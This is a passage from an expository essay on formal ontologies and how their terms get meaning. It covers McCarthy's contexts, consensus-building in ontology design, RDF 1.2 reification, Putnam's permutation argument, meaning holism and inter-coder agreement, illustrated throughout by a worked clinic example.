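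R. V. Guha, who worked on these ideas with McCarthy, built them into Cyc as microtheories, which are sets of statements that rest on the same assumptions. Someone could enter knowledge about cars in a limited context, and other people could still use it in a larger one. Cyc requires consistency only within a microtheory, so one can contain the statement that vampires do not exist while another, for a novel, contains the statement that Dracula is a vampire. A microtheory can also inherit statements from more general ones, so people don't have to repeat in each one that a car is a physical object.

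### The sick doctor in two contexts

In the clinic, Ana treats Ben and Carla treats Ana, which the two axioms rule out. Suppose the clinic now splits its ontology. The staffing context has the class Clinician. The treatment context has the class Patient and the relation treats, with the axiom that anyone who receives treatment is a patient. One lifting rule connects them:

If ist(treatment, treats(x, y)), then ist(staffing, Clinician(x)).

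From the same two facts, a program can now conclude that Ana and Ben are patients in the treatment context and that Ana and Carla are clinicians in the staffing context. These conclusions don't contradict each other. A rule that no patient is a clinician would have to mention both classes, and neither context has both.

Logically, the clinic has just dropped axiom 1. With three people, the two contexts and the lifting rule allow exactly 1,193 situations, the same number as the original ontology without that axiom. McCarthy acknowledged that people can always "flatten" a set of contexts into one longer theory without contexts. The practical gain for the clinic is that the personnel office can revise its list of clinical jobs without consulting the wards, as long as the lifting rule remains correct.

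The clinic also loses a useful check. Suppose a clerk enters "Ben treats Ana" instead of "Ana treats Ben". If the records already list Ana as a clinician, the original ontology would produce a contradiction, and someone would look for the mistake. With two contexts, the program accepts the entry and concludes that Ben is a clinician.

The clinic could restore the check by dividing its contexts more finely, as McCarthy did with the blocks, so that each episode of care has its own context and both original axioms apply in every one. Ana is a clinician in the episode in which she treats Ben, and a patient in the episode in which Carla treats her. Adding episodes to a single ontology would also work, but with contexts the axioms can stay short because the context already specifies the episode. The axioms still rule out the nurse who bandages her own hand, since she would be patient and clinician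 in the same episode.

### Choosing contexts and lifting rules

Somebody has to decide where one episode ends and the next begins, because the logic doesn't determine it. Suppose Ana faints while stitching Ben's arm, and Ben, who is a nurse, looks after her. The records contradict each other if this counts as one episode, but are consistent if it counts as two.

The lifting rules raise the same difficulty. The personnel office wants to know when a clinician is too ill to work, so someone might write a rule that a patient in the treatment context is unavailable in the staffing context. This works for a clinician with pneumonia but not for one who is only getting a vaccination. McCarthy allowed lifting rules that hold by default unless a case is abnormal, but somebody still has to specify which cases are abnormal, much as the receptionist had to decide who was a patient. To answer the doctor's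 question about whether a patient was eating, a program would also have to identify which context the question belonged to. McCarthy wrote that programs should use the appropriate meaning automatically, but the formalism doesn't provide a way to find it.

McCarthy's most ambitious goal was a program that is never permanently stuck with its current concepts. It would treat each of its beliefs as true within some context, and it could move to an outer context and drop an assumption there. People can drop assumptions this way, as they did when they contemplated weightlessness long before anyone had experienced it. Jules Verne got the details wrong, because he thought travellers to the moon would feel the earth's pull until they reached a turning point and the moon's pull after it. In McCarthy's blocks theory, the meanings of "on" and "above" implicitly depend on gravity, so a program bound for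 space would have to identify that assumption and drop it.

McCarthy thought that there is no universal context, and that a program can therefore always step outside its outermost one unless someone has flattened its contexts into a single theory. He also saw that stepping outside is pointless unless the program then changes something, because otherwise it only restates its old beliefs in a more elaborate form. He called the question of when and how a program should do this "entirely an open subject". Formal contexts can therefore hold a revised concept, but people still have to come up with the revision.

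### Agreement that the work creates

People who write a shared ontology, or a lifting rule between two local ones, have to agree on what the terms mean. Neuhaus and Hastings (2022) argue in *Ontology Development is Consensus Creation, Not (Merely) Representation* that this agreement seldom exists beforehand. They think an ontologist's main job, and the one that takes the most time, is to bring the experts to an agreement. They reject the view that an ontologist collects what experts already accept and translates it into logic. The consensus they have in mind is a working agreement on which entities people are discussing and how to define them, and the experts may still disagree about much else.

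Agreement matters so much because evidence can't refute a definition. An ontology used for teaching OWL defines a pizza Margherita as having only mozzarella and tomato as toppings, whereas Italians also expect basil. The definition isn't false, since people can use the name as they like, but customers would complain if an Italian restaurant adopted it. Evidence could refute the claim that the Margherita is Italy's most popular pizza, because someone could check by counting.

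Neuhaus and Hastings's main example is the word "cell", whose definitions differ even though biologists can see cells under a microscope and agree that organisms consist of them. One dictionary definition requires a nucleus, which would exclude bacteria. An early definition in the Gene Ontology, a large shared vocabulary for what genes do, includes the cell wall. The Cell Ontology's definition covers cells in a laboratory dish, which come from an organism but are no longer part of one. Either Neuhaus or Hastings helped write a fourth definition, for an anatomy ontology. It took a group of experts several hours of intense discussion, and some of them thought the result was an unsatisfactory compromise.

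A textbook that Smith co-wrote recommends treating an ontology of a disputed field as provisional until scientists have settled the dispute. Neuhaus and Hastings reply that even in settled science, experts agree on the general picture but not on the details an ontology needs. They often don't realise this, because in conversation they adjust to one another without noticing. The disagreement appears only when they have to write a single definition.

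Neuhaus and Hastings suggest that the ontologist ask the experts to explain the project as if to a beginner, and draw a diagram while they talk. Experts correct an ontologist's mistakes more readily than a colleague's. If they start to argue about a word, the ontologist can give each possible meaning an empty label, such as x1 or x2, and ask which ones the ontology needs. If they can't agree on a definition, it is usually better to leave it out. Neuhaus and Hastings also advise against simplifications that hold only locally. "All swans are white" may suit a European bird database, but it makes the ontology useless in Australia. "All mute swans are white" would avoid the problem.

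This last piece of advice is in tension with the case for local ontologies. McCarthy would let Europeans keep the axiom that swans are white in their own context and use a lifting rule to handle black swans. Neuhaus and Hastings want an axiom that is true wherever anyone might use it, which takes more work at the start but leaves less for later users to discover. McCarthy's approach takes less work if few people outside Europe ever need the data.

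The thesis rests mostly on Neuhaus and Hastings's own experience, but it is believable, particularly because the hard part of their example was a term nobody expected to be difficult.

### Whether people must always take part

Neuhaus and Hastings infer from this that nobody can fully automate the development of a shared ontology. In 2022 they limited the claim to existing AI approaches. In *The illusory goal of automating ontology development* (2024), they dropped that limit and wrote that ontology engineering cannot be fully automated, with or without language models, because a participatory process "by definition" cannot be.

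One of their reasons is that a program learns from texts, and the texts disagree. If experts disagree about whether X is a kind of Y, the literature contains no consensus to extract, and the same language model may answer yes on one occasion and no on another. This is a good argument against a program that only extracts what is already there, but a much weaker one against a program that proposes a compromise, as human ontologists do when they face the same literature. Current language models can ask naive questions, summarise a disagreement and paraphrase rival definitions, which are the techniques Neuhaus and Hastings recommend to a human mediator. Inconsistent answers are also less of a problem once someone has saved one of them and everybody uses it.

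Their other reason would apply even to a perfect program. If an AI system could predict election results without error, people would still want to vote, because having a say is part of why the losers accept the result. Neuhaus and Hastings think that helping to shape a definition similarly leads experts to adopt it even when they don't much like it, and that they would ignore the same definition if a program had produced it without them.

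The analogy is only partly convincing. An election binds the losers, but scientists who dislike an ontology can usually decline to use it, so legitimacy matters less. Most users of a large ontology also had no part in writing it. Neuhaus and Hastings acknowledge that the Gene Ontology's developers are a small fraction of its intended users, and that people often adopt an ontology because it is already used for so much data. They also mention a company whose managers require everyone to use one. Participation evidently helps, but people adopt ontologies for other reasons too.

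The argument "by definition" is valid but proves little. If a process counts as participatory only when people take part, then no one can fully automate it, but this doesn't show that every useful shared ontology needs such a process. Where an ontology does need people's consent, a program cannot give that consent for them, though it could still write the drafts, find the conflicts and lead the discussion. Consent matters most when the categories affect people who can't opt out, such as the nurses whose work a hospital classifies or the office workers in Suchman's account of The Coordinator.

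### Recording rival readings side by side

When people can't agree, they can at least record who holds which view. Much of the web data that uses OWL ontologies is in RDF, a format that stores each fact as a triple, such as "Ana – treats – Ben". The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which maintains RDF, offers two ways to keep rival claims separate. The older way is to put each party's triples in a named graph, a set of triples with its own name. The clinic could have one graph for the billing office and another for the front desk, and run a reasoning program on either one alone.

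The newer way is to make a statement about a statement. W3C's *RDF 1.2 Concepts and Abstract Data Model* (2026) allows one triple to contain another without asserting it. In the specification's example, Bob claims that Alice's family name is Liddell. A node called a reifier stands for Bob's claim. One triple links the reifier to the proposition about Alice's name, and others can record that the claim is Bob's. Recording the claim this way does not commit anyone else to the name.

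Take the father who paid for his son's vaccination, and call him Dan. The billing office counts him as a patient and the front desk counts him as a visitor. The clinic could record:

- Claim 1: "Dan is a patient", made by the billing office.
- Claim 2: "Dan is a visitor", made by the front desk.

The clinic has asserted neither claim, so there is no contradiction even if an axiom forbids anyone from being both, and a program can't infer anything about Dan from the claims. The program can report that the two offices disagree, but someone has to choose a claim or write a rule for choosing one before it sends a bill.

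The record may also misdescribe the disagreement. In RDF 1.2, a name refers to the same thing inside a claim as outside it, so both offices' claims are about one class, Patient. If the billing office means "anyone with an invoice" and the front desk means "anyone a clinician has examined", the offices agree on all the facts about Dan and differ only in what they mean by "patient". To record that, the clinic needs two names for two classes. McCarthy's contexts are more flexible, since the same name can mean different things in different contexts.

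RDF 1.2 is not yet a finished standard, and RDF 1.1 was still the latest full Recommendation in late August 2026. On 7 April 2026, W3C published the central document of RDF 1.2 as a Candidate Recommendation, a stage for gathering experience from people who build software with it. W3C requires at least two independent implementations to pass every test in the new semantics' test suite before the semantics can leave this stage. CADE's *W3C publishes draft guide to changes in RDF 1.2* (2026) reported that W3C released a draft guide in July for people who already know the older version.

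The standard itself needed the kind of negotiation that Neuhaus and Hastings describe. According to KGC's *RDF 1.2 Status Report* (2026), the working group worked hard to accommodate different views of how to fix statements about statements, and reached consensus only in 2025. At a meeting that August, according to minutes published by W3C (2025), one member wanted the formal semantics to describe the new relationship between a reifier and a triple. Another replied that the semantics need only specify what the inner triple denotes, because the rest concerned the "intended meaning of the reifier". The specification now describes the link's meaning as "deliberately generic". A reifier can be a belief, a situation or an event, so whoever writes the data has to specify which.

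### Adjusting a reading until the argument is valid

Recording a claim with its source does not settle what the person who made it meant. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2019), in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, look for that meaning in people's arguments. They start from the hermeneutic circle, the observation that readers understand a whole text from its parts and each part from the whole. Likewise, how they formalise one sentence of an argument depends on how they have formalised the others so far. They also borrow the principle of charity from the philosopher Donald Davidson, who held that interpreters should choose the reading that makes the most sense of a speaker. For an argument, this means starting from the assumption that the conclusion follows from the premises.

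The method, which they call computational hermeneutics, is a loop:

1. A person writes a rough translation of the argument into logic.
2. Software checks whether the conclusion follows and whether the premises are consistent. Depending on the logic, it may produce a countermodel, a formal interpretation in which the premises are true and the conclusion is false.
3. The person changes a definition, adds an unstated premise or switches to a different logic, and runs the checks again.
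4. When the argument is valid, consistent and not circular, the person judges the translation by other standards too, and keeps the statements that work well as axioms about what the terms mean.
5. The person uses these axioms in the next round, or with the next argument, and may withdraw them later.

Two of the standards in step 4 come from the philosophers Jaroslav Peregrin and Vladimír Svoboda. A translation should not make intuitively bad arguments valid, and it should make as many intuitively good ones valid as possible. In the clinic, someone might argue, "No patient may prescribe drugs, and Ana is a patient, so Ana may not prescribe drugs for Ben." If the translation uses a single class Patient, this argument is valid, but the staff would reject it, so the translation fails. Translating the first premise as "No one may prescribe drugs in an episode in which they are the patient" makes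 the argument invalid. The new translation still has to make good arguments valid, such as "Carla is treating Ana, so Ana is a patient."

For debates with several arguments, Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also require that if one argument is supposed to attack another, the translations preserve the attack.

One of their cases is an argument for the existence of God by the philosopher E. J. Lowe. It concludes that there is a being that is concrete, in contrast to abstract things such as numbers, in every possible world. (A possible world is a complete way that things might have been.) After a first series of attempts, the software found a countermodel to this conclusion, in which one being was abstract in one world and concrete in another. Lowe's argument became valid in the second series of attempts, but Fuenmayor and Benzmüller went on to a seventh because they also wanted a simpler and philosophically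 more satisfying version. The final version has four premises:

1. Something is necessarily abstract.
2. Everything abstract is dependent.
3. Everything dependent depends on something independent.
4. Nothing contingent explains anything necessary.

It also has axioms about what the terms mean. A being is necessary if in every possible world it is either abstract or concrete, and otherwise it is contingent. One thing explains another exactly when the second depends on the first. Whatever is abstract is necessarily abstract, which excludes beings like the one in the countermodel.

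Something necessarily abstract, such as a number, is dependent, so it depends on some independent being, which therefore explains it. Because the number is necessary, that being cannot be contingent, so it exists in every world and is either abstract or concrete in each. If it were abstract in any world, it would also be abstract in this one, and therefore dependent. But it is independent, so it must be concrete in every world.

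The loop makes it easy to see which assumptions the conclusion requires. A reader who doubts the conclusion can ask whether numbers depend on anything, or whether explanation is the same as dependence. In the earlier version, explanation and dependence were separate relations connected by several premises, and necessity meant necessary existence. Searching for a better argument therefore changed what its terms meant. Reading an argument charitably encourages such changes, and Lowe might not have accepted all of them.

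The software's checks can also succeed for uninteresting reasons. To show that the final axioms are consistent, it produced a model with one being and two worlds, in which neither world is possible relative to itself or the other. Every statement "necessarily p" is true in such a model, because there are no possible worlds in which p could fail. The being therefore counts as necessarily concrete, even though it isn't concrete in one of the two worlds. The axioms also have a more sensible model, with a number that depends on a concrete being, but any model is enough to prove consistency. A person has to inspect the model to see whether it fits the intended meaning of the axioms.

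Fuenmayor and Benzmüller left the rough translation and the search for better definitions to people, and sketched how programs might take over these tasks. Language models can now attempt both. People would still have to judge which arguments are good, and their judgements may change as they see what follows from their definitions. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller therefore describe a conceptualization as a moving target. They think a conceptualization becomes definite only when someone writes a theory of it, whereas Guarino compares an ontology with intended models that already exist.

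## Can axioms fix what a term means?

To compare an ontology with its intended models, someone must first specify those models. Guarino, Oberle and Staab made the best-known attempt in *What Is an Ontology?* (2009). They assume that the people who build an ontology already have a conceptualization in their minds, formed by noticing what stays the same across many experiences. With this conceptualization, they can tell who is a patient and who is treating whom in all sorts of situations.

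The 2009 account represents such a conceptualization as three sets: the objects in the domain, the possible situations, and the concepts, which are functions like the one Guarino used in 1998 for the meaning of "above". The ontology's developers link each individual name to an object and each class or relation name to a concept. Each possible situation then yields one intended model, in which every name stands for whatever it picks out in that situation.

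In *Computational Ontologies and their Logical Models*, Guarino (2021) calls an ontology's axioms "meaning postulates", a term from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. Two examples are that a bachelor is not married, and that if x is on y, then y is not on x.

### Precision and coverage in the clinic

Coverage is the share of the intended models that the axioms allow, and precision is the share of the allowed models that are intended. In the clinic example, suppose the ontology's designers meant that only clinicians treat people, only patients receive treatment, clinicians may also be patients, and nobody treats themselves. A nurse who bandages her own hand would then not count as treating anyone.

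With three people, 322 situations fit these intentions. The original axioms allow only the 51 in which nobody is both patient and clinician. Exactly one person is both in another 99 situations, and exactly two people are both in 108. In the remaining 64, all three are both. Each of them may treat either of the others, so there are six possible treatments and 2⁶ combinations of them.

| Axioms | Situations allowed | Intended ones among them | Coverage | Precision |
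|---|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms 1 and 2 (the original ontology) | 51 | 51 | 16% | 100% |
| Axiom 2 only | 1,193 | 322 | 100% | 27% |
| Axiom 1 only | 13,824 | 51 | 16% | 0.4% |
| Axiom 2 and "nobody treats herself" | 322 | 322 | 100% | 100% |

The original ontology allows only situations its authors intended, but it rules out 271 others they meant to allow, including the sick doctor's. Without axiom 1, it allows all the intended situations and 871 others, in each of which somebody treats herself. Guarino rates high coverage with low precision as "less good" and the reverse as "bad". This seems right for the clinic, where an overly permissive ontology misses some clerical errors but an overly strict one makes the program reject true records.

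These percentages need some caution because they weight all situations equally, whether an ordinary morning or one in which everyone treats everyone. Most OWL ontologies also have infinitely many models, so such percentages can't be calculated for them. The example stipulated which situations were intended, but in a real project someone has to work that out. In the abstract of a talk listed by the Ontolog Forum, Megan Katsumi counts specifying the intended models among the critical issues in designing and evaluating ontologies in first-order logic.

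Low precision also allows people to agree by mistake. In Guarino's example, one party uses "service" for a commitment and another uses it for an action. A hospital might mean its commitment to send an ambulance at any hour, while an ambulance company means a particular trip. If the only axiom in both ontologies is that every service has a provider and a customer, both meanings satisfy it, and the two organizations could exchange records for months without a contradiction. A few more axioms would expose the difference. The hospital could add that every service is a commitment, the company could add that every service is an action, and both could accept that no commitment is an action. The first service record they shared would then produce a contradiction.

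Designers of lightweight vocabularies such as schema.org leave terms underspecified so that more people can reuse them. Guarino argues that such vocabularies cut development costs but help systems work together only if people already agree on what the terms mean. He had used similar reasoning in 1998 against integrating systems through many local ontologies. Two local ontologies may share models even though the models their authors intended do not overlap at all, so it seemed better to him to agree on one top-level ontology. This is a fair warning against merging local ontologies wherever they are compatible. It has less force against McCarthy's lifting rules, because whoever writes such a rule has to find out what each side means.

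### Neuhaus's objections

Neuhaus had long considered the 2009 account the best available, but raised six objections to it in *On the Definition of ‘Ontology’* (2017), three of them technical. One objection concerns the requirement that an ontology's models approximate the intended ones "as well as possible". If an ontologist adds a missing axiom, the new version is a better approximation, so by this requirement the old version was never an ontology. The clinic's original axioms would not count as one, and neither would most large ontologies in use, since people can nearly always add detail.

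Another technical objection is that the account defines intended models only for first-order logic. An OWL interpretation has ten components instead of three, so no OWL interpretation can be an intended model. The best possible OWL ontology would then be a contradictory one, because it has no models and so exactly matches the empty set of intended models. Defining a separate kind of conceptualization for OWL would make concepts depend on the language used. The account needs them to be independent of language to explain how Latin "feles" and German "Katze" can express the same concept.

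The last technical objection is that every intended model has the same domain. Neuhaus imagines an ontology of subway systems whose domain includes every possible passenger. If the domain contains 314,159,265,359 things, then "there are exactly 314,159,265,359 things" is true in all the intended models, and a conscientious ontologist should try to add an axiom to that effect. No real ontologist would do this or care about the number. The count of 322 has the same fault, because it is based on a domain in which Ana, Ben and Carla are the only people, so none of its intended models can include a fourth person.

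All three faults seem fixable. The definition could drop "as well as possible" and let the domain vary, and logicians could define intended models separately for each logic, though this would be less elegant. Precision and coverage would still be useful for comparing two versions of an ontology against the same set of cases.

Neuhaus also objects to the idea that people have such conceptualizations in their minds. The ontologist would have to store every situation a subway could be in, with all its possible passengers, which is more than any brain could hold. "There are no possible worlds in people's minds," Neuhaus writes. The functions in the 2009 account are at best a mathematical model of people's ability to classify new things. A function also has a value for every situation in advance, but the receptionist had no view about the healthy woman who came for a vaccination until she thought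 about it. In such cases, there may be no fact about what the ontology's authors intended.

Neuhaus also knows that aspens and birches are different deciduous trees with white bark, but cannot tell them apart in a forest. If Neuhaus's concept of a birch were a function that returned the birches in any situation, Neuhaus should be able to tell them apart. Studying the leaves could improve Neuhaus's concept of a birch without changing which trees are birches.

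The remaining objection is that nobody has a conceptualization of everything in a large ontology. Each contributor to the Gene Ontology knows their own part well but may know little about the rest. A reviewer suggested that the conceptualization might be spread across many minds. Neuhaus found the idea interesting but wanted to know how it would relate to what any one person thinks.

When Neuhaus says "birch", the word refers to birches because other people can recognise them. The American philosopher Hilary Putnam made the same point about elms and beeches in 1975. This point implies that a word's connection to the world can depend partly on things outside the speaker's head.

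### Exchanging the objects

Even if the clinic adopts the axioms that scored 100% on both measures, they do not determine which relation the term "treats" refers to. The argument for this, associated with Putnam and W. V. Quine, uses only the definition of a formal interpretation.

Suppose Ana treats Ben, and Carla is neither patient nor clinician. We can then replace Ana with Ben, Ben with Carla, and Carla with Ana throughout the interpretation.

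| Name in the vocabulary | Ordinary interpretation | Shifted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Ana" | Ana | Ben |
| "Ben" | Ben | Carla |
| "Carla" | Carla | Ana |
| Clinician | {Ana} | {Ben} |
| Patient | {Ben} | {Carla} |
| treats | {(Ana, Ben)} | {(Ben, Carla)} |

The sentence "Ana treats Ben" is true under the ordinary interpretation because the pair (Ana, Ben) is in the relation. Under the shifted interpretation, "Ana" stands for Ben and "Ben" stands for Carla, and the sentence is still true because the pair (Ben, Carla) is in the shifted relation. "Carla treats Ana" is false under both. Every other atomic sentence also keeps its truth value, because the names and the relation shift together. Sentences built with "not", "and" or "or" keep theirs because they depend only on the truth values of their parts. Sentences about "everyone" keep theirs because the word still covers the same three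 people. Adding axioms cannot rule out the shifted interpretation, because any axiom that is true under the ordinary interpretation is also true under the shifted one.

The clinic's precision drops from 100% to one in six if we count interpretations instead of situations. Three names can go to three people in six ways, and each way gives 322 interpretations that satisfy the axioms, or 1,932 altogether. Under the 2009 account, an intended model must give each name to its proper bearer, so only 322 of the 1,932 are intended. Counting situations, as the earlier table did, presupposes that everybody already knows who Ana, Ben and Carla are.

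Suppose the clinic puts photographs on the records to make sure each name refers to the right person. The shifted reading of "treats" would then make "Ana treats Ben" false, and anyone who could see Ana treating Ben would notice. But the photographs and the observer exclude the shifted reading, not the axioms, which are true under it even when the names refer to the right people. If we apply the same exchange to the classes and the relation in all 322 intended situations, we get the same 322 situations in a different order.

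Adding an axiom can remove some ambiguities of this kind, but no axiom can remove the one created by the general exchange. Barton, Fabry and Ethier, in *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies* (2024), mention work by Garbacz on terms that an ontology describes in a perfectly symmetrical way, so that nothing in it shows which term is which. The clinic's perfect axioms have this symmetry. If someone reads Clinician as "patient", Patient as "clinician" and treats as "is treated by", the axioms all remain true. An axiom that no patient has more than one clinician would break the symmetry, as long as clinicians may have several patients.

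In *Reason, Truth and History* (1981), Putnam described an interpretation on which "cat" refers to cherries and "mat" to trees in the actual world, yet "A cat is on a mat" keeps its truth value in every possible situation. This is a problem for Guarino's idea of a "perfect" ontology. Guarino wrote in 1998 that the intended models of an ontology do not, in general, reveal which concepts it was meant to express, but he thought they would if the vocabulary were rich enough. An ontology of blocks, for example, might include every block's location, so that each model completely described one state of the world. A richer vocabulary lets the ontology distinguish more arrangements of the blocks, but a reinterpretation like Putnam's can exchange locations too, so even the perfect ontology leaves open what "location" refers to.

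### What connects words to things

Hardly anyone concludes from this that "treats" might really name the shifted relation. Philosophers who reject that conclusion usually look for something besides sentences to connect words to things.

Causation is one candidate for what fixes a term's meaning. Ana's parents gave her a name and other people learned it from them, so the causal chain behind the name leads back to her and not to Ben. Similarly, people introduced "treats" while dealing with doctors and the sick. In the clinic, a clerk puts a wristband with a barcode on Ana's arm, and whenever a nurse scans it, the program adds to Ana's record. The wristband makes the record about Ana, regardless of the axioms.

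Putnam answered that a causal theory of reference is itself a set of sentences, so someone can reinterpret "causes" along with everything else. David Lewis replied in *Putnam's Paradox* (1984) that the proposal is for causes themselves to fix reference, which is different from adding a sentence about causes to the theory. Lewis seems right, but accepting his reply means accepting that the axioms do not fix reference by themselves.

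Causal links can also leave several candidates for what a term refers to. Whatever affects Ana also affects a part of her and a stretch of her life. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "Gavagai" while pointing to a rabbit. As Barton and colleagues retell it, the word might refer to the rabbit, part of the rabbit or the rabbit's history, or the speaker might be suggesting they eat it. The rabbit's history is a realistic candidate, since Rovai found that a person in one British standard corresponds to a person's history in BFO. Rovai could detect the mismatch because both ontologies had enough axioms for a wrong mapping between them to cause problems. Axioms can therefore show that two terms must refer to different things, even though they can't establish what either term refers to.

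Lewis's own solution was that some properties and relations are more natural than others and that, other things being equal, words refer to the more natural ones. Being a birch is a reasonable candidate for a natural property. The shifted relation is a poor candidate for a natural relation, because whether it holds between Ben and Carla depends on what Ana does to Ben. Lewis's solution suits Smith's realism, which also relies on kinds that exist before anyone names them. It works less well for "patient", because the billing office and the front desk use the word differently to suit their own work, and neither use is obviously more natural.

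Wittgenstein's followers would explain meaning by practice instead. A nurse who hears "Ana is treating Ben" knows which bed to go to, and her colleagues correct her if she goes to the wrong one. Her training ties the words to particular people and actions without a definition. Practice explains better than natural kinds do how "patient" can have a settled use at one desk and a different one at another. It also means that an ontology file cannot convey the whole meaning of its terms to people without such training. Fabry (2025) observes in *From conceptualization to operationalized meaning via ontological components* that an ontology typically requires its authors and users to share a representation of its subject beforehand, which often confines its use to one domain.

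Some ontology builders would deny that any of this matters to a machine. On Gruber's view, only a program's behaviour counts, so two programs that draw the same conclusions from the same statements can work together. Exchanging the objects changes no conclusion, so it could not affect either program. This seems a good answer to Putnam's argument as far as reasoning goes. But unlike the shifted interpretation, a disagreement like the one over whether Dan is a patient shows up in the data, even when each office's records satisfy all the axioms. The billing office and the front desk agree about what follows from being a patient. The trouble arises before the reasoning starts, when somebody enters the record, or afterwards, when somebody sends a letter to everyone on the list.

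### Chairs, squirrels and meaning holism

If axioms cannot attach terms to things, they might still give each term a meaning through its relations to other terms. This raises the worry of meaning holism, the thesis that the meanings of all the words in a language depend on each other, so that a change in one changes all the rest. Barton and colleagues point out that if this were true of ontologies, adding a new heart disease to one medical ontology would alter the meaning of "continuant" in BFO, and with it the meanings of terms in every other ontology built on BFO. People could not then rely on a shared term to keep its meaning for long.

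They start with meanings given by definitions. One of their examples is a small ontology in which "inheres in" relates a function to the thing that has it:

- A chair is an entity in which a chair function inheres.
- A chair function is a function that inheres in a chair.

The ontology does not define "function" or "inheres in". Even if everyone understands those two terms the same way, the definitions of the other two terms are circular, and tables and doors, with their own functions, fit them as well as chairs do. The English versions are just as circular. If someone replaced the label "Chair" with the term's code, F_002, a reader could not tell that the definitions concern chairs.

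An ontologist could improve a definition of "chair" by mentioning seats and backs, but those terms also need definitions, and the chain of definitions must eventually stop or become circular. Barton and colleagues therefore recommend tying formal terms to definitions in ordinary language. They consider this only a partial remedy because, if Quine was right, English has the same problem. They conclude that two people who accept identical statements can never be certain they are referring to the same things.

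Certainty is a very high standard, since even English speakers who buy and sell chairs without difficulty can't prove that they mean the same thing by "chair". The more useful conclusion is that a formal ontology gets much of its meaning from a language its users already speak. Like the documentation in Gruber's Ontolingua, however, the remedy works only if a person reads the English.

To find out how far holism extends, Barton and colleagues distinguish analytic statements, which are true because of what their terms mean, from synthetic ones, whose truth also depends on the world. Suppose an ontology defines the term VH as a vertebrate with a heart, and biologists then find that the VHs are exactly the vertebrates with a kidney. The two statements look alike in OWL, but the difference matters if someone finds a vertebrate with a kidney and no heart. If the statement about hearts is the definition,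 the animal is not a VH and the statement about kidneys is false. If the statement about kidneys is the definition, the animal is a VH. Barton and colleagues suggest that ontologies label their axioms as analytic or synthetic, which to their knowledge hardly anyone does. An ontology's developers can decide where to draw the line between the two, even though Quine denied that a clear one exists.

Codes give ontologists another advantage over ordinary speakers. Putnam asked what we would say if cats turned out to be robots from Mars. In everyday English, it is unclear whether we would have learned that cats are not animals or that there are no cats. An ontology can keep one code for animals that meow, which would then have no members on Earth, and create a second code for robots that meow. The label "cat" can move to the second code, so people can still call their pets cats.

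Barton and colleagues then propose that the meaning of a class term is the set of necessary conditions on it that follow from the analytic axioms, apart from trivial ones. Suppose an ontology contains only the axiom that every squirrel is an animal. Three additions have different effects:

1. Adding "every koala is an animal" does not change the meaning of "squirrel", because it puts no new condition on squirrels.
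2. Adding "every black squirrel is a squirrel" does not change it either. It gives a sufficient condition for being a squirrel, but not a necessary one.
3. Adding "no squirrel is a building" changes the meaning of both "squirrel" and "building", because each now has to exclude the other.

Adding a condition to "animal" would usually change "squirrel" as well. Changes in meaning therefore mostly pass from general terms to specific ones, and they spread much less than holism predicts. *Meaning Holism and Indeterminacy of Reference in Ontologies (Extended Abstract)* (2025) narrows the definition further by leaving out any condition that reduces to a simpler one. For example, if every squirrel is an animal, saying that every squirrel is an animal or a building adds nothing.

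In the clinic example, someone could add Pharmacist as a kind of clinician without changing what "clinician" means. Adding an axiom that no pharmacist is a patient would change the meaning of "patient", which might surprise a hospital that had reused the term. Dropping axiom 1 would change the meanings of both "patient" and "clinician".

But the finding that holism is limited depends on the definition Barton and colleagues propose. They also consider a broader definition that includes sufficient conditions, under which every new kind of squirrel changes the meaning of "squirrel". They reject it partly because it would make work with interconnected ontologies nearly impossible. Yet people do connect ontologies, so perhaps they tolerate many small changes in meaning. Either definition could be right about meaning and still not help people predict which changes will cause problems.

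The holism that remains can still cause practical problems. Barton and colleagues advise ontologists not to add or change analytic necessary conditions on a term that others may have reused, but to create a new term or contact the original author. *The Massive Problem of Remote Changes in Ontology Reuse* describes a similar risk on the web, where people link their data to terms in other people's ontologies and those ontologies later change. Someone who publishes a correct axiom can therefore change what records mean elsewhere, and the people who keep those records may not find out.

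### How to test what axioms add

The permutation argument is a theorem about formal interpretations, so no experiment will overturn it. An experiment also cannot choose between the ordinary and shifted readings if both predict the same behaviour. Ontology builders still do not know whether adding axioms leads other people to apply the terms as the builders would, especially in cases that nobody foresaw.

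Someone could test this with three groups of receptionists from different clinics. One group would get only the labels, such as "patient", another would also get English definitions, and the third would get the labels, definitions and axioms, with a program that reported contradictions. All three would classify the same unusual visitors, and researchers would compare their answers with those given independently by the people who wrote the ontology. If Guarino is right about precision, the group with axioms should do best, and stricter axioms should increase its lead. Winograd and Flores's argument suggests that experience at a front desk would matter more and that the axioms would help little with the strangest cases. If Barton and colleagues are right about natural language, the English definitions should make a large difference. Studies of trained coders provide part of this evidence.

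Such a test needs a record of what the authors intended, which is hard to get. Guarino (2004) warned in *Toward a Formal Evaluation of Ontology Quality* that ontologies need quality control, as other software does, but that software engineers' usual measures do not work for them. Gangemi, Catenacci and colleagues, in *Modelling Ontology Evaluation and Validation*, call the difficulty of getting such a record the matching problem. Experts' knowledge includes practices and know-how that their documents may not contain. Evaluators can ask the experts what they think of the ontology, or measure it against texts and database records, taken as a sample of what the experts know. Gangemi and colleagues thought the second approach could make evaluation faster and less subjective but would probably always need human judgement as well. A sample of past records would also be least informative about new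 kinds of case.

Asking experts works only as far as they agree. Suppose one of the clinic's authors thinks that a nurse who bandages her own hand is treating herself, and so intends all 1,193 situations that axiom 2 allows. The axioms that scored 100% on both measures would still have 100% precision for this author, but their coverage would fall to 27%.

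## Do trained people apply the same categories in the same way?

If a fixed vocabulary determined how people interpret cases, two trained people would put the same case in the same class. Researchers have often tested this in medicine, where hospitals need codes for what doctors write in free text. Several people code the same material independently, and the researchers count how often their codes match.

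### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two receptionists each sort the same 100 arrivals at a clinic into patients and others. They agree that 86 are patients and 6 are not. They disagree about the remaining 8, and each labels a different four of them "patient". Their raw agreement is 92%, but this partly reflects how often each of them used the label "patient", which was 90 times. If they had assigned the same number of each label at random, both would have said "patient" for about 81 arrivals (0.9 × 0.9 × 100) and "other" for about one (0.1 × 0.1 × 100), an agreement of about 82%.

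Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the agreement beyond chance with the most that was possible:

kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

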